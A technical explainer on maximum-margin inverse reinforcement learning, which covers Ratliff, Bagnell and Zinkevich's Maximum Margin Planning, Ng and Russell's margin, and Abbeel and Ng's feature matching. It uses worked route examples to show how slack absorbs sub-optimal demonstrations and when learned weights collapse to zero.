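# Maximum-margin inverse reinforcement learning: sub-optimal demonstrations and convergence

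## Learning a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward an agent is pursuing from a record of what the agent does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a given reward and searches for behaviour that maximises it. Maximum-margin methods look for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour earns more than every alternative by a clear margin. The standard version is Maximum Margin Planning (MMP), which Nathan Ratliff, Andrew Bagnell and Martin Zinkevich published in 2006.

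Learning a reward from behaviour is useful when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify. Many people can drive, but Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, admitted that they could not confidently write down a reward for driving well. Engineers often adjust rewards by hand until the behaviour looks right. An alternative is to train a model to copy the driver's action in each situation. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, in *Learning to Search*, object that such a model doesn't look ahead, so its designer has to encode the long-term consequences of an action in the features of the current situation, and small errors in single steps can add up to a route that never reaches the goal. With a learned reward, a planner does the looking ahead and can plan routes on maps that the demonstrator never saw. According to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic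 Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the largest published application so far is on Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

### Routes, frequencies and features

The usual model of the agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and a reward for each state-action pair. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, in every state. A planner is any algorithm that takes an MDP and returns a policy with the highest expected total reward.

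Suppose a walker crosses a small park divided into squares. The states are the squares, the actions are steps to a neighbouring square, and three routes lead from one gate to the other. The road route covers six squares of road. The grass route crosses four squares of grass. The mixed route covers four squares of road and then two of grass.

| Route | Road squares | Grass squares | Total cost if road costs 1 and grass 2 | Total cost if road and grass both cost 1 |
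|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Grass | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Mixed | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

The state-action frequencies of a policy, written μ, are the expected numbers of times it takes each action in each state. They are all zeros and ones for a fixed route, but include halves if the walker flips a coin at the gate. Ratliff and colleagues treat these frequencies as a flow, in which whatever enters a square must leave it, except at the start and the goal. Every set of frequencies that obeys this rule corresponds to a policy, so we can search over vectors with linear constraints instead of searching over policies directly.

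Features describe each state-action pair, here as "road" or "grass". The matrix F has one column of features for each pair, and the product Fμ gives the feature counts of a policy: (6, 0) for the road route, (0, 4) for the grass route and (4, 2) for the mixed one. A linear reward assigns a weight to each feature, so the total reward of a policy is w·Fμ. With weights of −1 for road and −2 for grass, the road route scores −6 and the other two score −8 each. Path planners usually work with cost, which is the negative of reward.

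### Too many rewards fit

Stuart Russell stated the inverse problem in 1998. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) describe it as the problem of determining the reward that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of the physical environment.

Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. If every reward is zero, all policies collect the same total, so the demonstrated policy is optimal along with every other. Doubling all the weights also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Many sensible rewards fit too. If grass and road squares both carry a penalty, a walker who takes the road route reveals only that the penalty for grass is at least 1.5 times the penalty for road, so ratios of 1.6 and 16 both fit. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed because the data don't determine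 a single solution. More demonstrations of the same route on the same map would not help.

This makes it hard even to say how wrong a learned reward is. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn against comparing two rewards number by number, because rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it leaves the best policy unchanged, while a difference at a few state-action pairs can change behaviour a great deal. Adding a constant is only guaranteed to preserve the best policy if every policy runs for the same length of time. In the park, an extra penalty of 10 per square changes the routes' total penalties from 6 and 8 to 66 and 48, so the grass route becomes the better one. Arora and Doshi prefer to measure how much value the learned policy loses relative to the expert's, with both policies scored under the true reward. This test is sound in a simulation,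 where the experimenter knows the true reward, but unusable almost everywhere else.

In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) follow a 2021 approach that estimates the whole set of rewards compatible with the demonstrations and leaves the choice of one for later. In the park example, that set is every pair of costs with a ratio of 1.5 or more, plus the degenerate cases. A planner needs a single reward, though, and earlier researchers looked for a principle for choosing one.

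### Ng and Russell's margin

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed one in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They first characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and then picked the one that most sharply separates this policy from its rivals. Write Q(s, a) for the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the demonstrated policy afterwards, and a* for the action that the demonstrator takes there. Their method for a finite set of states then amounts to

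maximise Σₛ [Q(s, a*) − the largest Q(s, a) among the other actions] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|,

over rewards R that make the demonstrated policy optimal and whose size never exceeds a fixed bound. The bracket is the margin. It rules out the zero reward as long as some other reward earns a margin worth its penalty. The bound is there because otherwise one could multiply R by a million and get a million times the margin. The last term favours small rewards that are zero in most states (and if λ is large enough, the zero reward wins again). Everything here is linear or easily made so, which means that a standard linear-programming solver can do the work.

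However, the walker's behaviour gives no evidence that the true reward has a wide margin. If penalties are limited to between 0 and 1, the reward that puts the road route furthest ahead of the other two gives grass a penalty of 1 and road a penalty of 0. This produces the right behaviour on this map. But suppose grass is really only 1.6 times as tiring as road for the walker, and a new map offers a choice between twenty squares of road and three of grass. The walker would cross the grass, while a planner using the learned reward would choose the road.

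An algorithm may converge, and its policy may match the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, while the learned reward is still wrong in a way that shows up only on another map. Convergence, imitation and the correctness of the reward are separate questions for any method of this kind, and success on one is little evidence of success on the others.

Ng and Russell's formulation also assumes that the demonstrated policy is optimal. If no reward in the permitted class makes it optimal, the constraints have no useful solution. For large or continuous state spaces, where the reward has to be a combination of features, they penalised violated constraints rather than ruling them out, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024). MMP later included similar slack from the start.

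### Abbeel and Ng's feature matching

Four years later Abbeel and Ng gave up on finding the true reward and asked only for a policy that does as well as the expert. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights w* that nobody knows but whose absolute values add up to at most 1. If the learner's feature counts lie within a distance ε of the expert's, then the two total rewards, w*·Fμ for each, differ by at most ε, whatever w* is. (Abbeel and Ng discount later steps by a factor γ below 1, so that an endless run has a finite total.) The algorithm closes that distance step by step:

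1. Start with any policy and compute its feature counts.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats the best of the policies found so far by the largest amount t.
3. Stop if t is no greater than ε.
4. Otherwise plan with w as the reward, add the resulting policy to the collection and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is a maximum-margin problem that a support vector machine solver can handle. With k features, the algorithm needs at most on the order of k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)) rounds. A human can then inspect the collection of policies and pick one, or the computer can mix several by choosing one at random at the start of each run, so that the average feature counts come close to the expert's.

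The paper also shows that 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ) demonstrated trajectories are enough for this guarantee to hold with probability 1−δ. For 64 features, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible total and 95 per cent confidence, that is about 100,000 trajectories. In practice, on 128 by 128 grids with 64 features, a handful of trajectories brought the learner close to the expert, while methods that copied actions directly needed many more.

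Abbeel and Ng's method formally assumes less of the expert than Ng and Russell did: the expert tries to maximise the reward "without necessarily succeeding". But the guarantee is relative to the expert, so the mixed policy does about as well as the expert, neither much worse nor much better. If the demonstrator collects half of the available reward, the learned policy also collects about half. The grid experiments do not test this, because their demonstrations came from an optimal policy. In a second set of experiments, one author drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including "nasty", which meant hitting as many cars as possible. The learner picked up every style, and in the nasty one its collision count was slightly higher than the teacher's (0.133 against 0.117). In the "nice" style, the teacher was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left lane. The learned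 driving looked right, but the weights barely reflected that preference, at 0.0078 for the middle lane and 0.0077 for the left. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

Ratliff and colleagues criticise feature matching more harshly. They argue that on real problems there is almost never an optimal policy with the demonstrated feature counts, because human experts are rarely optimal and the MDP only approximates the real world they act in. Feature matching therefore resorts to random mixtures of policies, but infinitely many mixtures can have the same counts and behave very differently. If a walker takes the road on half the days and the grass on the other half, the average count is (3, 2), and a single route with three squares of road and two of grass, if one existed, would match it just as well. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, from 2008,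 chose one randomised policy among the candidates. MMP, which came earlier, instead used tools from the theory of classification.

### From two classes to whole paths

A support vector machine sorts examples into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. It gives an example with features x the score w·x and predicts the class from the sign. Training asks for more than the right sign. For an example with label y, the product y(w·x) should be at least 1. Any correct score could meet this requirement if w were simply scaled up, so training finds the shortest w that meets it. The distance from an example to the boundary between the classes is the size of its score divided by the length of w, so the shortest w gives the widest margin. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − y(w·x)) penalises examples that fall short. A correct score of 1.5 gives a loss of 0, a correct score of 0.4 gives 0.6, and a score of 2 on the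 wrong side gives 3. The hinge loss is never smaller than the count of mistakes (1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one), and unlike that count it is convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. It also has no upper limit, so one badly misclassified example can add as much to the total loss as dozens of marginal ones.

Labelling each square separately, according to whether the walker will step on it, is likely to produce scattered squares that do not join into a path. Structured prediction instead scores a whole object, such as a path, a sentence's parse tree or a written word, as one answer. But each wrong answer would need its own margin constraint, and even a five-letter word has 26⁵ possible answers, close to 12 million.

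Ben Taskar, Carlos Guestrin and Daphne Koller showed in 2003 how to manage this for labellings that break up into small overlapping parts. They also made the margin proportional to the error, so the correct reading must outscore one with three wrong letters by three times the margin required for one with a single wrong letter. In 2004 and 2005, Ioannis Tsochantaridis and colleagues gave a procedure for a wider range of structures. It finds the constraint that the current weights violate most, adds it to a short working list, solves the small problem and repeats. Both lines of work use the fact that if the right answer satisfies the hardest margin constraint, it satisfies them all. In an MDP, a planner can find the alternative policy that gives the hardest constraint. MMP therefore replaces Taskar's labellings with policies, and requires the demonstrated policy to outscore each alternative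 by a margin that grows with their disagreement. With only two candidates and a simple count of errors, this approach reduces to the ordinary support vector machine.

Ratliff and colleagues changed the problem by defining success as low disagreement with the demonstrated behaviour. They make no assumption about whether the demonstrator was maximising any reward, so a flawed demonstration no longer contradicts the premise of the method. It still affects the objective, in a way that depends on the flaw.

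### Three kinds of sub-optimal demonstration

Random error is the most familiar kind of sub-optimality. The walker means to take the road but occasionally strays on to the grass for a square or two. These slips differ from day to day, so if they are small and have no common direction, a large collection of demonstrations still indicates the intended route.

Demonstrations can contradict each other even when nobody makes a mistake. If one walker takes the road and another takes the grass, each is optimal under some reward. Both are optimal under the same reward only when the cost ratio is exactly 1.5, and then they tie, so neither has any margin over the other. Data from several people will often contain such contradictions, but Osa and colleagues point out that many imitation methods implicitly assume a single expert.

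Some behaviour is not optimal under any reward the features can express. For example, if each road square carries a penalty r and each grass square a penalty g, the mixed route has a total penalty of 4r + 2g, while the other two routes average 3r + 2g. As long as r is positive, at least one of those two has a lower penalty than the mixed route, whatever the value of g. The walker may still have an excellent reason for taking the mixed route, such as a view of the pond from the fourth square. Adding a feature for the view can make the route optimal, so this kind of sub-optimality depends on the feature set as much as on the person. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward differs from the closest weighted sum of the features by a small amount in each state, their learner falls short of the expert by an amount proportional to that difference.

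A single recording may not show whether the walker took the mixed route by mistake. If they take it every morning for a month, it is probably not a mistake, and another month of recordings will not bring the data any closer to a route the planner can return.

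## The maximum margin planning objective

MMP can learn from several maps at once. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) builds each training example from a reward-free MDP, a feature matrix, a demonstration and a loss vector. For a robot driving across country, the features might be map layers for elevation, slope and vegetation. The demonstration can be a single path or a complete policy, because state-action frequencies describe both. The loss vector assigns each state-action pair a non-negative penalty for visiting it when the demonstration does not.

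Fᵢ, μᵢ and lᵢ denote the features, the demonstrated frequencies and the loss vector of example i. A policy with frequencies μ on that example's map has a loss of lᵢ·μ, the sum of the losses of its state-action pairs, weighted by how often it visits them. The weights w have no subscript because all the examples share them, so a path through a town and a path through a forest both shape the same weights. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, by contrast, works within a single MDP.

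### The margin constraints

The demonstration has to beat every policy by that policy's loss. For each example i and each policy μ that is possible on its map,

w·Fᵢμᵢ ≥ w·Fᵢμ + lᵢ·μ.

The more a policy differs from the demonstration, the larger its loss and the further its reward must be below the demonstration's. The demonstration should have a loss of zero because it is one of the policies μ, and a positive loss would require its reward to be greater than itself.

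Suppose a walker can cross a town by four routes, E, B, C and D, and takes E. Each route has a length in minutes and a risk score, and its cost is a·minutes + b·risk, where a and b are the weights to learn. Neither weight may be negative. This is a simple way to keep costs from falling below zero, since A*, a standard algorithm for finding the lowest-cost path on a map, requires positive costs. With costs instead of rewards, the constraint is that, for each other route, the cost of E plus that route's loss must not exceed that route's cost.

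| Route | Minutes | Risk | Loss | Constraint | Cost if a = 0, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (demonstrated) | 5 | 1 | 0 | none | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 1 | b − a ≥ 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3b − 2a ≥ 2 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 2 | 1 | a + b ≥ 1 | 2 |

Many pairs of weights meet all three constraints. Like a support vector machine, MMP picks the smallest, which here means the pair that minimizes a² + b². Route B requires b to be at least 1 + a. Since a is at least 0, b is at least 1, so no solution can be smaller than a = 0, b = 1. This pair also satisfies the constraints for route C (3 ≥ 2) and route D (1 ≥ 1), so it is the solution.

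The learned cost gives time no weight, although the walker never showed that time doesn't matter. E is the lowest-cost route whenever b is greater than a, so we can infer from the demonstration only that the walker would give up more than a minute to avoid a point of risk. The weights a = 1, b = 2 also satisfy every constraint, as do a = 1, b = 100. Suppose a new map has a ten-minute route of risk 3 and an hour-long route of risk 2. With a = 0 and b = 1, the planner chooses the hour-long route. With a = 1 and b = 2, it chooses the ten-minute route, which has a cost of 16, compared with 64 for the other. The demonstration is compatible with both sets of weights, and the learned a is zero only because of the preference for small weights.

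A second demonstration could correct this. Suppose the same walker, on another map, chooses a five-minute route of risk 3 over a twenty-minute route of risk 2, and the rejected route has a loss of 1. That adds the constraint 15a − b ≥ 1, and the smallest weights become a = 1/7 and b = 8/7. A point of risk is now worth eight minutes, though the two choices are compatible with any value between one and fifteen minutes.

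The designer can also supply information that the demonstrations lack. Ratliff and colleagues suggest penalising the distance of w from a prior guess instead of from zero, or adding constraints such as "this terrain costs at least twice as much as that one". With a prior guess of a = 1, b = 2 in the four-route example, the learned weights would equal the guess, because it already meets every constraint.

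The preference for small weights also depends on the units of the features. In their later *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues warn that a feature with ten times the range of another will probably dominate the learned cost, because a small weight on it has as much effect as a large weight on the other.

### One planning problem per example

Four routes need three constraints, but a real map has too many routes to list. On a grid of 20 by 20 squares, a walker who steps only right or up can get from one corner square to the opposite one in more than 35 billion ways.

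As in other structured prediction problems, only the hardest constraint matters. Here it is the constraint for the policy with the largest value of w·Fᵢμ + lᵢ·μ. Both terms are sums over state-action pairs, so finding this policy is an ordinary planning problem in which each pair's loss is added to its reward. Ratliff and colleagues call this loss-augmented planning, and an existing planner can solve it unmodified.

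Adding the loss to the reward makes bad moves more attractive during training, which Ratliff and colleagues compare to a handicap. If the demonstration is still the best policy with the loss added, it beats every other policy by at least the required margin under the original reward. In the four-route example with a = 0 and b = 1, subtracting each route's loss from its cost leaves E, B and D tied at 1 and C at 2. Because B and D tie with E, they are the routes that stop the weights from getting any smaller.

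### The quadratic program

Often no weights satisfy every constraint, so each example gets a slack variable ζᵢ, which measures how far its hardest constraint falls short. MMP then minimises a combination of slack and weight size:

minimise (λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ βᵢ ζᵢ^q

subject to w·Fᵢμᵢ + ζᵢ ≥ the largest value of (w·Fᵢμ + lᵢ·μ) over all policies μ, for each example i.

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, n is the number of examples, and λ is the regularisation weight, which controls how heavily large weights are penalised relative to slack. The 2006 paper first writes this with a coefficient γ on the slack instead, where γ is 1/λ. The scale βᵢ and the exponent q adjust the penalty on slack.

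A quadratic program minimises a quadratic expression under linear constraints, and off-the-shelf solvers exist for it. The maximum on the right of the constraint isn't linear, but Taskar, Chatalbashev and colleagues (2005), in *Learning Structured Prediction Models*, had already used linear-programming duality to remove such a maximum from a structured margin problem. Finding the best policy in an MDP is a linear program over state-action frequencies. Every linear program that has an optimum also has a dual, a minimisation problem with the same optimal value. For planning, the dual looks for a number v(x) for each state x such that, for every action a,

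v(x) ≥ reward of (x, a) + loss of (x, a) + expected v of the next state.

At each state, any v that satisfies these inequalities is at least as large as the best total a policy can collect from that state onwards, and the smallest such v equals that total. To verify that the demonstration's reward plus slack is at least as large as the best augmented total, it is therefore enough to find one v that satisfies the inequalities and whose value at the start is no larger than that reward plus slack. The solver can search for v together with w and ζ, and every constraint is now linear.

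The result has one constraint for each example, plus one for each state-action pair in each example. On the 20 by 20 grid, with eight possible moves from a square, there are at most 3,201 constraints instead of 35 billion. But on a map of 1,000 by 1,000 squares, a single example needs about 8 million constraints and a million values of v.

Ratliff and colleagues argue that solving this program is at least as hard as solving one MDP by linear programming, which is often much slower than a specialised planner. In *Subgradient Methods for Maximum Margin Structured Learning*, a workshop paper from the same year, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) call the direct approach intractable in practice. The compact program is therefore mainly of theoretical interest, as proof that the problem has a manageable exact form. In *Cutting-Plane Training of Structural SVMs*, Joachims (2009) points out that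 the working list of Tsochantaridis and colleagues is another way around the difficulty, because a polynomial number of the original constraints is enough for a solution of any desired accuracy.

### The structured hinge objective

The constraints can also disappear altogether. At the optimum, each slack is exactly as large as the violation it covers, because any extra slack would raise the objective for nothing. So ζᵢ equals the best augmented total minus the demonstration's reward, and substituting this into the objective gives

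c(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ βᵢ [ max over μ of (w·Fᵢμ + lᵢ·μ) − w·Fᵢμᵢ ]^q + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The only remaining unknowns are the weights, one per feature, regardless of the map's size. To evaluate the bracket, we run a planner once on the augmented map. The bracket is never negative, because the demonstration is among the policies in the maximum. It is convex in w, because it is a maximum of linear functions minus a linear function. It has kinks where the best policy on the augmented map changes, so the optimiser must be able to handle them.

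For the four routes, the bracket is the largest of 0, 1 + a − b, 2 + 2a − 3b and 1 − a − b. With β = q = 1, minimising the objective again gives a = 0, b = 1 with no slack when λ ≤ 1, but gives a = 0, b = 0.5 with a slack of 0.5 when λ = 2. Weights that satisfy every constraint still exist at λ = 2, but their larger norm would add more to the objective than removing the slack would subtract. E is still the lowest-cost route, but its margin over B and D is half what the constraints require.

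The scale βᵢ corrects for the length of each demonstration. Slack adds up over a whole path, so a long demonstration can have a large slack even when the planner reproduces nearly all of it. In their experiments, Ratliff and colleagues divided each slack by the length of its demonstration before raising it to the power q. For example, suppose q is 1, a path of 400 squares has a slack of 40, and a path of 20 squares has a slack of 10. Without the correction, the long path contributes four times as much to the objective as the short one. With the correction, the long path contributes 0.1 and the short path contributes 0.5.

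The exponent q determines how the objective weighs one large violation against several small ones. With q = 1, slacks of 4 and 0 contribute the same total as slacks of 2 and 2. With q = 2, the first pair contributes 16 and the second 8, so the objective favours spreading violations out. Squaring a convex, non-negative function keeps it convex, so the objective is still convex with q = 2. The 2006 experiments used q = 2. *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2007) uses q = 1 and omits β to present the main parts of the theory as simply as possible.

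### Why slack bounds the loss

Training aims to produce a planner whose policies have a low loss. That loss is hard to minimise directly because, as the weights change gradually, it stays flat while the planner returns the same route, then jumps when another route becomes the best. The slack changes continuously with the weights and is never smaller than the loss.

To see why, let μ* be the policy that the planner returns under the learned reward, with no loss added. The slack is the largest value of w·Fᵢμ + lᵢ·μ − w·Fᵢμᵢ over all policies, so it is at least the value for μ*. That value is the loss of μ* plus the difference between its reward and the demonstration's. The difference can't be negative, because no policy has a higher reward than μ*, so the slack is at least the loss of μ*. For example, if the average slack is 0.3, the average loss on the training examples is at most 0.3 (with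 β and q equal to 1).

The slack is an upper bound on the loss, so it can be large even when the loss is small. If the four-route cost counts only minutes, with a = 1 and b = 0, the planner takes route C, the loss is 2 and the slack is 4. With a = 10 and b = 0, the planner takes the same route and the loss is still 2, but the slack is 22. A large slack may mean that the behaviour is bad, or only that the weights are large and slightly wrong. If all the weights are zero, the slack of each example equals the loss of its worst possible policy, so the bound becomes informative only when training has brought the slack well below that level.

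### Choosing the loss

For path planning, Ratliff and colleagues first define the loss as the number of states that the planner visits but the expert did not, so every square on the demonstrated path has a loss of 0 and every other square has a loss of 1. For a general MDP, they suggest penalising actions that differ from the expert's in states the expert reaches, or penalising visits to states the expert never enters.

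Simple counting treats a route one square to the left of the demonstration as no better than a route on the other side of the valley, but few people draw or drive a path precisely enough for one square to matter. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results by smoothing the loss, so that it rises gradually from 0 on the demonstrated path to 1 far away from it. In the navigation study in *Learning to Search*, the loss of a square at distance d from the nearest demonstrated square has the form 1 − exp(−d²/σ²), where σ sets how quickly the loss rises with distance. If σ is two squares, a twenty-square route parallel to the demonstration has a loss of about 4.4 when it is one square away and about 19.6 when it is four squares away. Simple counting would give a loss of 20 in both cases.

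The loss must be a sum over state-action pairs because a planner adds up rewards that way. A loss of 1 for any route that departs from the demonstration, and 0 otherwise, doesn't fit this form. The loss added by a wrong square would depend on whether the route had already strayed, which an MDP can't represent unless each state also records that information. Averaging causes a similar problem. The navigation study divides the total loss by the length of the route, which makes sense for comparing finished routes. But a planner can't do this while building a route, because each square's contribution would depend on how many more were to come.

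Even with smoothing, a loss that counts new squares doesn't penalize a planner for skipping squares the expert visited. If the expert steps right and then up, a planner that can move diagonally may skip the corner square and still have zero loss, because it visits no square that the expert avoided. If every square has a positive cost and a diagonal step costs no more than any other, the shortcut also costs less than the demonstration under any weights. No choice of w can then satisfy the constraint for that path without slack.

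The loss can also encode the designer's knowledge. Ratliff and colleagues propose giving a high loss to state-action pairs known to be poor choices, such as driving along the edge of a drop. The demonstration then has to beat routes through those places by a larger margin, even if no demonstration came near them.

### Why the margin grows with the loss

A simpler method would require the same margin, say 1, over every alternative. If a route differs from the demonstration in only one square, where the vegetation reading is 0.01 higher, a margin of 1 would require a weight of 100 on vegetation. The objective penalizes large weights, and the distinction between the two routes is unimportant anyway. With a smoothed loss of 0.2 for the neighbouring square, a weight of 20 would be enough. Routes that go badly wrong usually differ from the demonstration in many squares, so there are more feature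 differences to produce a large margin.

A fixed margin also gives a weaker guarantee. The slack would then bound only a loss that is 1 if the planner's route contains any error and 0 otherwise. To bound the number of wrong squares, we would have to multiply the slack by the length of the longest possible wrong route. Ratliff and colleagues make the same point about their online learning bound, which would be much weaker and would depend on the size of the map if the margin did not grow with the loss.

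In a 2007 paper, Ratliff and colleagues tested the difference on handwritten words, where the loss is the number of wrong letters. They trained on 600 examples and tested on 5,500, and repeated this ten times. Training with a margin that grew with the loss generalised noticeably better than training with a fixed margin of 1. A perceptron, which requires no margin, overfitted quickly and did worst. All the methods used the same step sizes and the same λ, so separate tuning might have narrowed the gaps. Words are also much shorter than routes, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the advantage would be on a map.

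Tsochantaridis and colleagues had proposed keeping the margin fixed and multiplying the slack by the loss instead, so that a violation by a very bad answer is penalized more than the same violation by a nearly correct one. This is less practical for planning because the hardest constraint to satisfy belongs to the policy with the largest product of loss and violation. A product of two totals can't be split into separate terms for each square, as MMP's sum of reward and loss can.

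### Imitation without a theory of the expert

Ratliff and colleagues write that MMP "is agnostic about a real underlying MDP or reward function". They say it relates to feature matching as discriminative learning relates to generative learning. A generative method models how the data came about, while a discriminative one only learns to predict the right output. Feature matching assumes that the expert acts nearly optimally in the MDP and that the learner can nearly match the expert's feature counts. MMP assumes only that the goal is to reproduce the expert's behaviour.

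The argument for the upper bound supports this claim because it uses the fact that the learned policy is optimal under the learned reward and makes no assumption about how the expert chose the demonstration. The bound therefore holds for good demonstrations, poor ones and even a path drawn at random, although the slack would probably stay high for a random path.

MMP still needs assumptions about what counts as success and which policies the planner can produce. The designer chooses the loss, and the planner can only return policies that are optimal under some weights on the given features. Ratliff and colleagues describe the MDP as a way to structure decisions and provide a plausible class of experts to compete with.

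Nearly a decade later, Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, repeated that MMP does not assume that the teacher is an optimal controller "or even cares about a reward function". He added that successful imitation can also provide guarantees about the teacher's reward, if there is one. For example, suppose each square has a cost to the teacher between 0 and 1, and the learned route replaces three of the teacher's squares with three others. The learned route is then at most 3 worse by the teacher's own standards, whatever the true costs are and even if the learned weights do not resemble them.

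## How slack absorbs sub-optimal demonstrations

Slack is an upper bound on the loss and, by the same argument, on the demonstration's shortfall, which is the gap between the best policy's reward and the demonstration's own. The slack is at least the shortfall plus the loss of the planner's route. A demonstration that is sub-optimal under the learned weights therefore always adds to the objective, and the minimum it adds grows with the shortfall.

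Suppose the walker with four routes through town takes D one morning, which takes six minutes and has a risk of 2. E is faster and safer than D, and B is faster with the same risk, so no sensible traveller would choose D. Let the losses of E, B and C against this demonstration be 1, 2 and 2. Under the weights learned earlier, a = 0 and b = 1, D costs 2 and E costs 1. Adding E's loss of 1 to this difference of 1 gives a slack of 2.

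In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues describe each example's term in the objective as how sub-optimal the example is under the current cost function. This is slightly inaccurate because the term also includes the margin. When all the weights are zero, the four routes tie, so D has no shortfall, but its slack is still 2. The shortfall is measured under the learned weights, which may be far from the walker's own.

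Researchers in inverse optimisation, a branch of operations research that infers an objective from observed decisions, often train on the shortfall alone. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) uses this "suboptimality loss", which is zero when the observed choice is optimal under the weights, as it always is when all the weights are zero. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023) adds a margin to the loss. In special cases, this "augmented" version is the same as the structured support vector machine that MMP is based on.

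### What one mistake does to hard constraints

Without slack, the demonstration of D would require 6a + 2b + 1 ≤ 5a + b, or a + b ≤ −1, which no non-negative weights satisfy. Adding good demonstrations doesn't help, because all the hard constraints must hold at once. Even with a thousand recordings of E, one recording of D leaves the program with no solution.

Dropping the margin makes the program feasible again, but only with a = b = 0, because the constraint becomes a + b ≤ 0 and the weights must be non-negative. If negative weights were allowed, a = −1 and b = 0 would make D optimal with the full margin, but they would imply that the walker enjoys every extra minute. A* could not plan with such negative costs, and few designers would believe them.

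Feature matching has the same problem. When the expert is sub-optimal, Abbeel and Ng's step for choosing the weights may return w = 0 with a margin of t = 0 (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*).

Inverse optimisation methods differ in whether they allow for sub-optimal decisions. In their review *Inverse Optimization*, Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021) call a method classical if it requires every observed decision to be exactly optimal, and data-driven if it penalises the misfit instead. Classical methods suit design problems, such as setting tolls so that drivers choose a particular road, while data-driven methods suit estimation from noisy or inconsistent behaviour, where there may be no parameters that make all the decisions optimal. MMP with slack is data-driven in this sense.

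### The same mistake among good demonstrations

With slack, the program always has a solution. If D is the only demonstration, its slack is

max(0, 1 + a + b, 2 + 2a, 2 + 3a − 2b).

The third entry comes from route B and can't fall below 2. The slack equals 2 whenever a = 0 and b is between 0 and 1, and the penalty on large weights then makes a = b = 0 the solution. All four routes tie under these weights, so the planner's choice depends on how it breaks ties.

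Now suppose the walker takes E on three mornings and D on one. With β = q = 1, the objective averages the four slacks. As b rises from 0.5 to 1 with a at zero, the slack of each E demonstration falls at a rate of 1 and D's slack stays at 2, so the average falls at a rate of 0.75. The penalty on the weights rises at a rate of λb, so the objective keeps falling until b = 1 as long as λ is at most 0.75. Raising b beyond 1 doesn't lower the objective further, because the E demonstrations have no slack left and D's slack starts to grow.

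The result is a = 0, b = 1, the same weights that E gives by itself. (An optimiser with a fixed step size keeps circling this point instead of settling on it.) D's slack is 2, a quarter of which is added to the average in the objective. Otherwise, the bad demonstration only lowers the upper limit of the range of λ that gives these weights, from 1 when every demonstration was E to 0.75. For λ a little above 0.75, the learned b falls to 0.75/λ, but E is still the lowest-cost route.

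This result doesn't require E's three-to-one majority. With one demonstration of E and three of D, the weights are still a = 0, b = 1 for λ up to 0.25. No non-negative weights make D better than E, and D's slack doesn't depend on b between b = 0 and b = 1, so D doesn't push b away from the value learned from E. A bad demonstration does more harm if some weights could justify it.

### When the learned weights are zero

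The weights collapse to zero if and only if no direction away from w = 0 reduces the average slack. At w = 0 every policy has the same reward, so each slack equals the highest loss that any policy can have on that map. For a small enough step in a direction d, only the policies with that highest loss affect the slack, so the slack of example i changes in proportion to the largest value of d·(Fᵢμ − Fᵢμᵢ) among them. The penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² grows with the square of the step, so for a small enough step it cannot cancel a reduction in the average slack.

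Suppose that for each example we can find a mixture μ̄ᵢ of its maximal-loss policies such that, with β = q = 1,

(1/n) Σᵢ Fᵢμ̄ᵢ = (1/n) Σᵢ Fᵢμᵢ.

The largest value in a set is never below a weighted average of the set, so the total change in slack is at least d·(Σᵢ Fᵢμ̄ᵢ − Σᵢ Fᵢμᵢ), which is zero. So no small step lowers the objective, and because the objective is convex, no larger step does either. Conversely, if no such mixtures exist, a plane separates the demonstrations' average from every average the mixtures can produce, and a step perpendicular to that plane reduces the slack. The weights are therefore zero exactly when mixtures of the worst policies can match the demonstrations' average feature counts. Setting w = 0 in the subgradient that Ratliff and colleagues derive gives the same condition. For other values of β and q, each example counts in proportion to βᵢ times its maximal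 loss to the power q − 1.

Requiring non-negative costs makes the condition easier to meet, because the mixture of maximal-loss routes then only has to be no higher than the demonstrations in every feature. Against D, the maximal-loss routes are C and B, which takes four minutes and has a risk of 2. B alone is no higher than D in either feature, so the weights are zero. Against E, the only maximal-loss route is C, whose risk of 4 is above E's risk of 1, so the weights are not zero. In the three-to-one mixture of demonstrations, the average risk is 1.25, but the maximal-loss routes average at least 3.5, so the weights are not zero there either.

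λ doesn't appear in the condition. If the weights are zero at one positive value of λ, they are zero at all of them, and no amount of tuning will help. More copies of the same demonstrations won't either, because the averages stay the same.

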